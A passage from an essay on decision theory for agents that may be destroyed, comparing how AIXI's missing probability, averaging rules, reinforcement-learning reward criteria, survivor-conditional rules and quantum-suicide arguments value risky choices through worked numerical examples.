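On the death reading, adding a constant k to every reward can reverse the agent's choice, as it did for the expected-total rule. Always choosing action 1 is then worth 1 + k, and always choosing action 2 is worth (2 + k)/3 because the agent receives k only while the history lasts. The two are equal at k = −1/2, and the agent prefers action 2 when k is lower.

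On the ignorance reading, the values are 1 + k and 4/3 + k, so action 2 leads by 1/3 for any constant k. Every distribution in the core sums to one and covers only infinite histories, so adding k to the utility of each one raises every expected value, including the lowest, by exactly k.

| Added to every reward | Always action 1, either reading | Always action 2, death reading | Always action 2, ignorance reading |
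|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

When k = −1, the possible rewards are 0 and 1. This meets the condition of Wyeth and Hutter's theorem, so the death and ignorance readings agree. For summed rewards, the ignorance reading is in effect the death reading with the lowest reward counted as zero.

In the running example, this would make the risky road more attractive. If the agent's predictions ran out after the first stage in half of the cases, the worst continuation would be nine stages at 2, the lowest utility on either road. The unlucky history would total 21 instead of 3, and the risky road would be worth 25.5 against 20 for the safe one. That valuation would be sensible if the agent only lost track of the future, but very poor if it was destroyed.

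### Negative rewards and what a computer can approximate

An agent with only negative rewards seeks death on the death reading, but avoids the same actions on the ignorance reading. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 0 and the agent expects −0.5 at every step, with the same weights as before. If none of its programs predicts anything after an action, that action has value 0 on the death reading, so the agent takes it. On the ignorance reading the action has value −1, because the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 at every step, so the agent avoids it.

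The ignorance reading also has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter show that if a computer can approximate both the utility of endless histories and the probabilities of histories from below, then it can approximate the Choquet value from below, meaning that it can produce estimates that never fall and that approach the true value. Their theorem covers non-negative utilities, but one can handle bounded negative rewards by adding a constant and subtracting it at the end.

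A computer can estimate the agent's value by running all the programs for longer and longer. At any moment, some of them have not yet printed their next percept and may never do so. If the computer gives these the lowest possible value, any percept that arrives later can only raise the estimate, but if it counts them as dead and worth 0, a later percept with a negative reward lowers it. With negative rewards, the estimate under the death reading can therefore rise or fall as the programs run, and in general no computer can approximate that reading's value from below.

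This does not make AIXI practical, because an agent has to compare the values of several actions to choose one, and it can never tell how far its rising estimates are from the true values. Leike and Hutter show that exact ties are a particular problem, because the agent cannot reliably recognise them. They avoid this problem by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin of the best.

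Much also depends on whether the definition of value credits rewards earned before a history ends. An older definition of AIXI's value counted only histories that continue forever. In the perilous environment, it would assign a value of 0 to always choosing action 2, since the agent has no chance of surviving forever. When the future is infinite, a computer can't approximate even a nearly optimal policy under the older definition, but it can under the newer one.

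Easier computation is not evidence about what the missing probability means. When rewards are non-negative and include 0, the two readings give the same value function, so neither has an advantage.

### Does the gap track destruction?

The best argument for interpreting missing probability as death is that the interpretation is general. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that a semimeasure can represent any sequence of death probabilities, and that the agent can take the danger into account without an explicit concept of death. This shows that missing probability can represent a risk of death, but not that the gaps in AIXI's own predictions occur where the agent is in danger. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that they do.

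Wyeth doubts that missing probability means death, mainly because AIXI does not model itself as part of its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running their mind. If a rock crushed the machine that AIXI controlled, AIXI could predict a blank camera image and actions that no longer had any effect. Its sequence of percepts would continue, so it could expect the machine's destruction without any probability going missing.

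Probability can also be missing when the agent is in no danger. A short program can print percepts up to some easily described point and then stop, and short programs carry the most weight. Missing probability therefore tends to be concentrated after histories that are simple to describe, such as a thousand identical percepts in a row. The agent's destruction may be one such point, but there are many others.

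The gap also behaves strangely as an estimate of risk. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that, as the agent survives longer, the gap shrinks towards zero along its actual history, even in a dangerous environment. The agent only ever observes its own survival, so it becomes confident that it is safe. This result is unsurprising on the ignorance reading, because each new percept rules out the programs that had stopped before it, so fewer of the remaining programs are likely to stop.

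Further evidence comes from sequences that never end. In one example, an adversary chooses every other bit, and each bit in between repeats the one before it. A person would soon learn to predict the repeated bits. Yet *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* cites a proof that for some such sequences, Solomonoff's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to one. It does converge to one if the probabilities of the two possible bits are rescaled to sum to one. The failure therefore comes from the missing probability, which keeps returning even though the sequence continues forever. A predictor that treated it as a chance of the sequence ending would be wrong repeatedly.

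This evidence also has gaps. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) note that the original proof of convergence relies on a private communication, and they found no public version of it. They prove that the squares of the rescaled predictor's errors have a finite sum, so the errors shrink to zero, but for some patterns the sum of the errors themselves has no upper limit. They also think the unrescaled predictor fails only in some versions of Solomonoff's method.

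It is also unclear how much this matters for an agent. An adversary chooses the unpredictable bits, and an agent that chooses its own actions may never produce such a sequence. The rescaling result also concerns deterministic patterns, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random ones. Even where rescaling improves prediction, using it to choose actions can be dangerous. In the perilous environment, it removes the risk from the calculation, which is a fatal mistake if the risk is real.

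### Whether ignorance calls for pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance, as they do, does not by itself justify having the agent assume the worst. They suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities instead.

In the perilous environment, pessimism doesn't change the choice. The missing steps have rewards between 1 and 2, so always choosing action 2 is worth between 4/3 and 2 under every distribution in the core, which is more than action 1 is worth. The choice depends instead on whether the history ends. If 0 is also a possible reward, the range widens to between 2/3 and 2, so a pessimist chooses action 1 and an optimist chooses action 2.

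One argument for pessimism is that an agent can steer only towards outcomes it can predict, so the parts of the future it cannot predict will tend to turn out worse than the parts it has worked to improve. This is a reason to expect mediocre outcomes in the unpredicted parts, but it does not justify assuming the worst possible result at every step.

Another argument is that Solomonoff's method already gives the worst continuation a noticeable probability, because a short program can reproduce a simple history and then output the lowest reward forever. A similarly short program can output the highest reward forever, so this argument, if it works, supports giving some weight to both extremes, not just the worst.

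Neither argument establishes how the agent should value a danger it understands. If its programs correctly predict that a fall will destroy it and leave its camera blank, no probability is missing, and the core contains only one distribution. The agent still needs a utility for the blank stages after the fall. Setting that utility equal to the value of not existing reintroduces the zero point, which the ignorance reading had seemed to make unnecessary.

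## Averaging over the length of a life

An agent that sums its stage utilities needs a zero point, and moving that point can change its choices. Averaging removes this need, but there are two ways to average when histories differ in length. The expected-average rule averages within each history and then weights those averages by probability, while the pooled-average rule divides the expected total by the expected number of stages.

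On the safe road, both rules give 20/10 = 2. On the risky road, the unlucky history averages 3/1 = 3 and the lucky one 30/10 = 3, so the expected average is 3. The pooled average is also 16.5/5.5 = 3. An agent following either rule therefore takes the risky road. It would do so even if the chance of destruction were 99 per cent, because every stage on that road is worth 3, so the average is 3 however long the agent survives.

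### The case for averaging

Subtracting c from every stage utility lowers the value of every policy by exactly c, under either rule:

Σ p(h) · [S(h) − c·n(h)] / n(h) = Σ p(h) · S(h) / n(h) − c

[Σ p(h) · S(h) − c · E[n]] / E[n] = [Σ p(h) · S(h)] / E[n] − c

Averaging utility over the length of a life ranks policies the same way wherever the zero point is. An agent that sums utility switches roads once c passes 7/9, while an agent that averages it takes the risky road for every value of c.

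*Aggregating utility across time* considers averaging for this reason, and because it avoids favoring a long life that is barely tolerable. Three thousand stages worth 0.01 each have an average of 0.01, while ten stages worth 3 each have an average of 3. Averaging also removes the appeal of the devil's offers in the lifespan dilemma, because ten happy years have no higher average than one happy year.

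### When the two averages disagree

The rules agree on the two roads only because every stage of a given road has the same utility. Suppose the first stage of the risky road is worth 6 and each later stage is worth 1. The unlucky history averages 6 and the lucky one 1.5, so the expected average is 3.75 and an agent using that rule takes the risky road. The pooled average is 10.5/5.5, about 1.9, so an agent using that rule takes the safe road. The rules disagree because the expected-average rule gives the two histories equal weight, since they are equally likely, while the pooled-average rule gives the ten-stage history ten times the weight of the one-stage history.

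The essay gives an example in which weighting by history leads to strange beliefs. A fair coin decides whether you die soon after waking up (heads) or live a long life (tails), and you want your beliefs to be accurate on average over your remaining life. If you wake up confident in heads and are wrong, you soon find out, and the mistake hardly affects your average over a long life. If you are right, that accurate belief is the only one in the average. Suppose the long life has ten stages, you learn the truth after the first, and inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. Under the expected-average rule, you should then wake up about 91 per cent confident in heads, whereas the pooled-average rule gives 50 per cent, as it should for a fair coin.

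Biologists have argued about whether the same two formulas describe how animals look for food, with energy in place of utility and time in place of stages. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, call them the expectation of ratios and the ratio of expectations. They gave six starlings a choice between two keys. One key delivered food after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. The other delivered the same amount after a single delay, which a computer adjusted until the bird chose both keys equally often. The ratio of expectations predicts that this delay would settle at 31.5 seconds, the mean of the other two. The expectation of ratios, counting only the delay to food, predicts about 4.8 seconds. The delay settled at about 5.6 seconds.

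The birds' behaviour does not show which rule is better for them. The usual theoretical argument for the ratio of expectations is that a bird that eats sooner can use the time it saves to find more food. The food it forgoes by waiting is proportional to the length of the wait. An agent destroyed after one stage saves no time in this sense, since it cannot spend the other nine stages elsewhere.

### Why the pooled rule violates independence

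The expected-average rule is ordinary expected utility with U(h) = S(h)/n(h), so it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The pooled-average rule is a ratio of two expectations and violates independence.

Compare one stage of 3 with ten stages of 2. The pooled-average rule prefers the short history, 3 against 2. Now mix each of them half and half with the same third history, ten stages of 0:

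| Option | Expected total | Expected stages | Pooled average | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten stages of 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| One stage of 3, or ten of 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| Ten stages of 2, or ten of 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled preference reverses, although both options were mixed with the same thing in the same proportion. The stage of 3 makes up only one in eleven of the expected stages in its mixture, whereas the ten stages of 2 make up half of theirs, so the zeros lower the average more in the first mixture.

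This can make the agent abandon its plans. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets ten stages of 0 or a choice between ten stages of 2 and a single stage of 3. Before the toss, it plans to take the ten stages of 2, because the average across both branches is then 1 rather than 0.27. If it wins the toss and drops the zeros from its calculation, it takes the single stage of 3 and is destroyed nine stages earlier than it had planned. It could stick to the plan by keeping the zeros, but then its choice would depend on a future that can no longer happen.

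The pooled-average rule still satisfies betweenness, a weaker condition than independence. A mixture of two options always has a pooled average between theirs, so the agent never prefers a gamble to both of the options it mixes. Some theories of choice under risk require betweenness but not independence. A defender of the pooled-average rule could do the same, but would still need to explain why the length of a history should affect its weight in the way this rule requires.

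### Long, terrible lives

The essay's objections to averaging utilities don't involve risk, so they apply equally to both rules. In its first case, a long life with a utility of −10 at every stage has a higher average than a one-stage life with a utility of −11. An agent that averages would choose the long life, however many terrible stages it contained.

This case is a problem for any rule that does not use the zero point. If we add 11 to every stage, the comparison becomes one between a long life at 1 per stage and a single stage at 0. The long life seems clearly better in this second pair, but such a rule must rank both pairs the same way. To prefer the long life in one pair and the short life in the other, the agent has to know which stages are better than not existing. The main advantage of averaging is that it does not need this information.

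The second case starts with six stages at 10. Adding one miserable stage at −5 gives an average of 55/7, or about 7.86. Adding three tolerable stages at 3 gives 69/9, or about 7.67. Both additions lower the average, but the miserable stage lowers it less because there is only one of it. The essay allows that somebody might prefer the miserable stage to the three tolerable ones, but denies that rationality requires everyone to. That claim seems modest, and it is enough for the objection, since the averaging rules are supposed to govern how every agent combines its stage utilities.

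### Giving up good stages

Averaging can also make an agent choose destruction when its future would be good. Suppose it has lived through five stages at utility 10 and can either stop existing or have five more stages at utility 6. Stopping leaves its lifetime average at 10, while continuing lowers it to 80/10 = 8. The agent therefore stops, although it would have enjoyed each of the five further stages.

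Another stage raises the average only if it is better than the average so far, so the better an agent's past has been, the less reason it has to continue. After five stages at −10, five more at −9 would raise the average to −9.5, so the agent would choose to continue. An agent with a good past might choose to stop even if its future would be much better than that.

An agent that sums utility instead of averaging it does not have this problem. Its past adds the same amount to every option, so it can leave the past out of the comparison.

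### Averaging only the future

An agent that averages could also ignore its past, and the essay refers to averaging over "future utilities". After five stages at 10, five more at 6 would then have a value of 6. But immediate destruction leaves no future stages, so the average is 0/0, which is undefined.

The agent needs a value for this case before it can compare the two options. If that value is 0, the agent continues. But if we subtract 7 from every stage utility and leave the value of destruction at 0, continuing is worth −1 and the agent stops. The zero point matters again, and we have to choose it separately from the averaging rule.

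If at least one more stage is certain, the average is always defined, but the agent still places no value on survival. It would prefer one stage with utility 7 followed by destruction to a hundred stages with utility 6.

Ignoring the past also leads to changes of plan. In the earlier example, the agent has six stages at 10, followed by either one stage at −5 or three stages at 3. At the start, its whole life lies ahead, so it plans to end with the stage at −5. After the six good stages, it compares −5 with 3 and switches to the other ending. If it foresaw this at the start, it would want to commit itself to the ending at −5.

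Under the expected-average rule, counting the past prevents these changes of plan, because the agent judges the same complete histories at every point. But the agent may then refuse a good future because its past was better.

### Long-run average reward

Reinforcement learning has an average of its own. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, define the gain of a policy as its expected total reward over N steps, divided by N, as N grows without limit:

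g = lim (1/N) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1)]

The divisor counts every time step, including any after the agent is destroyed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses average reward for tasks that may continue forever. For tasks that end, it adds an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

These two conventions do not combine well. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, point out that an agent whose task has ended keeps receiving zeros, which pull its long-run average down to zero. On the two roads, no history totals more than 30, so both roads have a gain of 0. Immediate destruction and destruction after a million excellent stages would also both have a gain of 0.

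Undiscounted sums have the opposite limitation. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes that they are finite only if the reward is zero in every state the agent keeps returning to. A steady reward of 2 per step adds up to infinity but averages 2. Undiscounted sums therefore suit tasks that end, but an endless task can still be scored by its average reward. Discounting later rewards also keeps an endless sum finite, and Hisaki and Ono note that most reinforcement learning methods that use neural networks discount rewards instead of averaging them.

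Long-run average reward can still take destruction into account if survivors continue forever. Suppose the two roads had no stage limit. The safe road would have a gain of 2, while the risky road would give an even chance of averaging 3 or 0 per stage, for a gain of 1.5. The agent would take the safe road, unlike an agent using either of the other averages. Because the divisor is the same for every history, the stages lost to destruction count as zeros, as they do under the expected-total rule. The choice therefore also depends on the zero point. If we subtracted more than 1 from the reward of every stage in which the agent exists, and left the reward after destruction at 0, the agent would switch to the risky road.

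Yu and Heidt develop methods for settings where a mistake can be permanent. A robot might go down a slope that it cannot climb back up, or damage its parts on a risky route. The best achievable gain then depends on where the agent is, because it cannot return from some regions.

Long-run averages can also be applied to a task that ends by restarting it each time. In *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang (2020) proves that the long-run average reward of an endlessly restarted task equals the expected total reward of one run divided by its expected length, which is the pooled-average rule. On the risky road, each run lasts 5.5 stages on average and earns 16.5, so the repeated task earns 3 per stage.

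The pooled-average rule therefore makes sense for someone who operates a series of robots and can replace each one immediately and at no cost. Like the starling, the operator can use the time that a short run saves. An agent with only one life has no next run, so the argument gives it no reason to follow the rule.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes both ways of modelling a task that ends, using either total reward with a final state worth zero or average reward with restarts. The choice matters if a policy affects how long each run lasts. The safe road is better by total reward, 20 against 16.5, but the risky road is better by average reward, 3 against 2.

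An agent that restarts after being destroyed loses nothing by it, so researchers often add a penalty for destruction. Hisaki and Ono trained simulated robots to walk, returning them to the start after a fall. An earlier method used a fixed penalty of 100, but Hisaki and Ono note that the best size is not obvious. They tried penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on a simulated four-legged robot, and 10 worked best. On the risky road, a penalty of k would lower the pooled average to (16.5 − k/2)/5.5, so the agent would switch to the safe road once k exceeded 11. This threshold does not depend on the zero point, but the penalty plays a similar role because it determines how much the agent will give up to avoid destruction.

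Hisaki and Ono's method sets a limit on how often the robot may fall and adjusts the penalty automatically to meet it. On the risky road, the robot is destroyed once every 11 stages on average, so any stricter limit would rule that road out. The designer has to decide how much destruction to allow instead of choosing a penalty.

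## Counting only the branches in which the agent survives

An agent could also compare policies by how well they turn out if it survives. Under the survivor-conditional rule, it drops every history in which it is destroyed, divides the probabilities of the rest by the overall chance of survival so that they sum to one, and takes the expected total utility.

On the risky road, the one surviving history has a total of 30 and a probability of 1/2. The overall chance of survival is also 1/2, so the rescaled probability is 1 and the road is worth 30. The safe road is worth 20, so the agent takes the risky road.

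It would do so at any chance of destruction below one. If that chance is q, the risky road is worth

(1 − q) · 30 / (1 − q) = 30

An agent that follows this rule would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of destruction to raise the utility of each stage from 2 to 2.01, because its total utility if it survives would rise from 20 to 20.1. It also ignores whatever happens to it before it is destroyed. If the single stage of the unlucky history had a utility of −1,000 instead of 3, the risky road would still be worth 30. The value is undefined only when destruction is certain, because it is then 0/0.

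As with averaging, moving the zero point does not change how the two roads compare. Every surviving history has ten stages, so subtracting c from each stage lowers the value of both roads by 10c. If surviving histories differed in length, the zero point would matter again.

### Removing the bad outcomes

Conditioning on survival can make destruction attractive. Suppose an agent has savings of $100,000 and its utility equals the amount of money it has. It can bet everything on one number at a roulette wheel with 38 pockets, which would leave it with $3.6 million if it won and nothing if it lost. If it survives either way, the bet is worth 1/38 of $3.6 million, or about $94,700, so the agent declines it and keeps its savings. But if it arranges to die painlessly whenever it loses, the 37 losing branches are excluded from the calculation. The bet is now worth $3.6 million, even though the only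 change is that the agent dies when it loses.

For the same reason, the agent can prefer a deadlier danger to a milder one. Suppose half of the survivors of the risky road are badly injured and each have a total of 5 instead of 30. The risky road is then worth 17.5, and the agent takes the safe one. If the injury were fatal, the risky road would be worth 30 again, and the agent would take it.

### A preference that reverses

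Like the pooled-average rule, the survivor-conditional rule divides by a quantity that depends on the policy, and it also violates independence. The violation appears when we mix each road with a life that has a total of 0 and that the agent is sure to survive, giving the road probability 1/4 and the life probability 3/4.

| Option | Σ p(h) · S(h), surviving histories | Chance of survival | Value |
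|---|---|---|---|
| Risky road | 15 | 1/2 | 30 |
| Safe road | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Risky road, or a life worth 0 | 3.75 | 7/8 | 4.29 |
| Safe road, or a life worth 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The agent prefers the risky road on its own but the safe road in the mixture. Destruction removes some of the good outcomes from the risky mixture, so the life worth 0 makes up 6/7 of the branches in which the agent survives, weighted by probability, compared with 3/4 in the safe mixture. The preference reverses whenever the chance of the life worth 0 is more than one half.

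An agent that follows the rule can therefore change its mind without learning anything about either road. It plans to take the safe road before it knows whether it will get the life worth 0, but takes the risky road once it learns that it won't.

### The argument from experience

The argument for the rule starts from the idea that nobody can experience being dead. It has four steps:

1. An agent can only experience futures in which it exists.
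2. A future matters to the agent only through what the agent experiences in it.
3. Futures without the agent therefore do not belong in its calculation.
4. The probabilities of the remaining futures have to sum to one, so the agent rescales them.

It is hard to deny that an agent experiences only the futures in which it exists. The claim that nothing else matters to it is much more controversial. Even if we accept this claim, it does not follow that the agent should leave the other futures out of its calculation. It could count each missing stage as 0, as the expected-total rule does.

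The argument also seems to prove too much, because if it worked in an ordinary world with one future, nobody would have a reason to avoid any risk of instant, painless death. Its defenders therefore usually rely on a theory in which the agent is certain to survive somewhere.

That theory is the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett published in 1957. Quantum mechanics gives a probability for each possible result of a measurement. In Everett's interpretation, every possible result happens in its own branch of reality, where a later version of the observer sees it. Each branch has a weight equal to the usual quantum probability of its result.

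### Quantum suicide

*The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Tegmark, 1997) describes a gun that measures a particle each time someone pulls the trigger, then either fires or only clicks, with equal probability. When the gun points at a sandbag, the experimenter hears a random series of bangs and clicks. She then stands in front of it. The gun works too fast for her to notice a shot, so the only later version of her that hears anything hears a click. Tegmark concludes that she should expect a click with certainty, and that after ten clicks she can reject interpretations with a single outcome at a confidence level of about 99.9 per cent. But her assistant sees her die in branches that make up 1,023/1,024 of the total weight.

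The philosopher Peter Lewis applied the same reasoning to an ordinary decision. You can join Schrödinger's cat for an hour in a box that has an even chance of filling with poison, or you can refuse and risk a punishment that is unpleasant but not life-threatening. Lewis argued that the many-minds version of Everett's theory has an absurd consequence: you should get into the box, because your only successor will come out unharmed. He rescaled the probabilities to cover only the outcomes in which you have a successor, as the survivor-conditional rule requires.

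An online forum discussed a version with money, called Quantum Russian Roulette, in which a quantum device kills fifteen of sixteen rich players and leaves the survivor very rich. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* quotes and rejects an argument that every player will experience only waking up $750,000 richer. If that sum comes from the other fifteen players, each of them has put in $50,000. A player therefore has a 1/16 chance of gaining $750,000 and a 15/16 chance of losing $50,000, so the expected gain is zero. All sixteen players would want to join if they followed the survivor-conditional rule, even though the game creates no money and kills fifteen of them in every branch.

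Few real dangers resemble these examples. Tegmark later wrote that the argument needs an abrupt transition, whereas dying is usually a gradual loss of awareness. The philosopher David Lewis thought that theories like Everett's do imply survival, but he worried about what it would be like. According to *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019), he believed the branching would leave us crippled, lonely and forever close to death. An agent that counted only surviving branches would have to give such branches great weight, so it would have reason to avoid many dangers that maim more often than they kill.

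### Caring about branches without oneself

The main objection to counting only the branches in which you survive is that you can care now about futures in which you don't exist. In *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* (2003), Papineau replied to Peter Lewis that you can weigh every outcome by its probability, whether or not a successor of yours experiences it. Half of the weight then goes to a branch in which you die, which is a very good reason to stay out of the box.

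Papineau gives the example of someone who wants their secret garden to flourish after their death, even though nobody will see it. This desire may be unusual, but it makes sense. He also points out that if a future is valuable because it contains your experiences, a future without them is worth less. Expected utility depends only on such comparisons, so you can have a reason to avoid being dead without thinking that it is bad in itself.

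The same point applies to decisions that don't involve branching. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, notes that people on their deathbeds still prefer some futures to others and act on those preferences. Decision theory uses the value an outcome has for the agent at the time of the choice, whether or not the agent will be alive to experience it. Someone who is certain to die tonight can sensibly decide who should inherit their house. The survivor-conditional rule can't rank their options, because they survive in no history and every option therefore has the undefined value 0/0.

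*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien, 2025) defends a narrower version of the argument. You can care about your garden and your family in every branch, but should leave out branches without you when valuing your own experiences. O'Brien separates the question of what will happen from the question of where you should expect to find yourself. The second question is about your successors, so branches without any are irrelevant to it. Similarly, if you ask what sort of home you could give a child, you can ignore the futures in which you have no child.

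This comparison shows that the conditional question makes sense, but not that its answer should settle the decision. You can know what sort of home you could give a child without knowing whether to have one, just as you can know that any survivor of the box will be fine without knowing whether to get in.

Papineau also objects to Peter Lewis's rescaling of the probabilities. He argues that although your successor can be certain of having survived, this does not mean you should be certain beforehand, when the chance is still 50 per cent. O'Brien replies that this assumes an objective chance, whereas in Everett's theory every outcome happens and the weights are not chances. The two sides disagree about how those weights should guide a choice. O'Brien's reply is fair, but it does not give a defender of the rule a positive reason to rescale the weights only when someone might die.

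Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, thinks the argument confuses two quantities. One is the amount of consciousness, which Mallah calls measure and takes to be proportional to the weight of the branches in which a person is alive. The other is the share of the remaining measure that has a particular experience. If nobody dies, the total measure stays constant and the two quantities are proportional. After one pull of Tegmark's trigger, the share that has heard a click is 100 per cent, but the total measure has halved.

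Mallah compares this with a universe large enough to contain many planets with identical copies of you. If all the copies play Russian roulette and half die slowly from their wounds, the game was obviously a bad idea. If that half died instantly instead, the survivors would be in exactly the same condition, so it is hard to see how the game would be better for them.

Mallah expects most people who believe in many worlds to multiply the quality of each experience by its measure and add up the results. For the two roads, this is the expected-total rule with branch weights instead of probabilities, so the safe road scores higher, 20 to 16.5. This differs from counting every branch equally because the sum depends on the branches' weights, not their number.

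Paul Tappenden had argued against Papineau that a person's expectations can differ from the branch weights when death is possible. Mallah replies that this would make sense only if the surviving branches gained consciousness whenever someone died in another branch, and nothing physical passes between branches to cause that. This reply is strong against anyone who thinks that no consciousness is lost, but weaker against O'Brien's defender of the rule, who can accept the loss and not care about it. Mallah concedes that no utility function is correct or incorrect, but reports that the believers he argued with did want more measure and had not realised that they would lose it.

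Price's view also makes it difficult to call the rule irrational for everyone. If all the branches are real, an agent can have preferences about the whole collection, and Price mentions quantum Russian roulette as a way of trading quantity for quality. The usual defence of independence is weaker here because it assumes that a coin lands on only one side, whereas in Everett's theory both results happen. The objections therefore show that an agent is free to care about branches in which it does not survive, without showing that it must.

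O'Brien accepts that the argument may end in a disagreement about values and tries to resolve that disagreement with a story. People depend on fusion reactors that, according to their best physics, should destroy everything within minutes. Decades pass and they are still alive, so most stop worrying and come to expect survival. O'Brien takes this as a sign that counting only surviving branches is the attitude people could accept.

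But the story describes only the people who survived. *Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell* imagines a pill that causes violent diarrhoea and also makes you believe that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who has taken the pill recommends it, but their recommendation gives you no reason to take it. The dispute also has practical consequences. Mallah reports that some people have considered trying quantum suicide. Their most common reason for not going through with it was concern for the people they would leave behind.

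### Planning for survival

Conditioning on survival is still useful for planning what to do afterwards. Expected total utility has two parts:

P(survive) · (expected total if it survives) + P(destroyed) · (expected total if it is destroyed)

On the risky road, the expected totals are 30 and 3, and the survivor-conditional rule counts only the 30. If two plans have the same chance of survival and the same results when the agent is destroyed, the survivor-conditional rule and the expected-total rule rank them in the same order, because the plans differ only in the expected total for survivors.

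A patient can assume that they will survive a dangerous operation when deciding where to recover from it, but not when deciding whether to have it, because having the operation changes their chance of survival.

Preparing for the future may also reduce utility now. Suppose a plan lowers an agent's utility by 1 before the danger and raises it by 5 afterward if the agent survives. In the branches where the agent survives, the plan has a net gain of 4. But if the chance of survival is 1/10, the expected benefit is only 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1, so the agent would do better to skip the plan.

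### What a surviving agent comes to believe

Tegmark's experimenter treats her survival as evidence for many worlds. Mallah disagrees, because if 200 people tried the experiment once, about 100 would survive whether or not other branches existed, so surviving is not evidence for or against many worlds. Survival is informative only when its probability differs between the competing hypotheses, as it does when an agent doesn't know how dangerous its world is.

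*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies this by comparing a risky world with a safe version that has the same possible percepts but no death. Solomonoff normalisation produces the safe version by rescaling the probabilities of the next percept at every step so that they sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375.

Normalising at each step differs from conditioning on surviving the whole history. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent through one of two doors. It dies nine times out of ten behind the left door and always survives behind the right. Normalising at each step leaves the probability of the left door at 1/2. Conditioning on survival reduces it to 1/11, because the agent went through the right door in most of the branches where it survives.

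The paper proves that an agent's belief in the true, risky world can never rise relative to its belief in the safe version. Each time the agent survives a step, it multiplies the ratio of the two beliefs by the chance of surviving that step. If the agent starts with equal confidence in both worlds and survives ten steps that each carry a 50 per cent chance of death, the ratio falls to 1/1,024. If these are the only two worlds it considers, it is then about 99.9 per cent confident that it was never in danger.

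This reasoning is sound. If 1,024 such agents started in each world, all of those in the safe world and about one in the risky world would survive ten steps. A survivor that believed it was in the safe world would therefore almost always be right. But any survivor in the risky world would believe the same thing, and its next step would be as dangerous as its first.

The same shift in belief drives AIXI's estimated chance of death towards zero along its actual path. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's predictions converge to those of the safe version. This limit requires the agent to survive forever, which has zero probability under a constant danger such as an even chance of death at every step. But the shift in belief begins with the first risk the agent survives.

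The theorem allows AIXI to become certain that it will live while still believing that some actions would kill it. In the paper's example, the agent can stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is fatal, and it never jumps. An agent that stays put receives exactly the same percepts whether the cliff is deadly or harmless, so it can't learn from experience which is true. It can therefore go on expecting a jump to kill it. Only dangers that it has faced and survived come to seem harmless.

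An agent that follows the expected-total rule can therefore end up acting as if it conditioned on survival. Suppose it believes with probability w that the risky road has its usual even chance of destruction, and otherwise that the road is safe and worth 30. The road's expected value is

16.5w + 30(1 − w) = 30 − 13.5w

The agent takes the risky road if w is below 20/27, or about 0.74. It starts with w = 0.9, which makes the risky road worth 17.85, so it prefers the safe one. Now suppose circumstances force it through the same danger twice and it survives.

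| Times survived | w | Value of the risky road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 17.85 | Safe |
| 1 | 0.82 | 18.95 | Safe |
| 2 | 0.69 | 20.65 | Risky |

With each escape, the value gets closer to 30, the figure the survivor-conditional rule gave from the start. The agent still counts destruction as a loss, but it no longer expects to be destroyed. Unlike an agent that follows the survivor-conditional rule, it could become cautious again if it saw others destroyed on the same road.

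## Adding up branches without weighting them by probability

The unweighted branch sum also leaves out every history in which the agent is destroyed, but it then adds up the totals of the surviving histories and ignores their probabilities instead of rescaling them. The safe road has one surviving history, worth 20, and the risky road has one worth 30, so the agent takes the risky road, however small its chance of survival.

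The rule makes most sense if every branch is real, as in Everett's interpretation. Price finds no adequate reason to care less about people in low-weight branches if they are as real as everyone else.

### A coin that doubles the value of a life

Suppose an agent on the safe road watches a stranger toss a coin at the first stage, and nothing else depends on how it lands. There are now two surviving histories, one for heads and one for tails, each with a total utility of 20. The unweighted sum doubles to 40. With probability weights, the value is still 1/2 × 20 + 1/2 × 20 = 20.

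Each further coin doubles the sum again, so the agent would accept a loss of utility to watch one. If watching the first coin lowers its utility by 9 in each history, the sum is 11 + 11 = 22, still more than 20. Ten coins create 1,024 histories, so the agent would give up the safe road for a life with a utility of only 0.02 in which it could watch ten coins, because the sum would be 20.48. One coin is also enough to make the safe road beat the risky one, 40 to 30, although it gives no information about the danger.

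If utilities are negative, the agent avoids looking at a coin. Subtracting 3 from every stage utility lowers the safe road's total to −10, and looking at a coin creates two such branches, which sum to −20. The agent would then prefer to be destroyed in one of them, since this would bring the sum back to −10.

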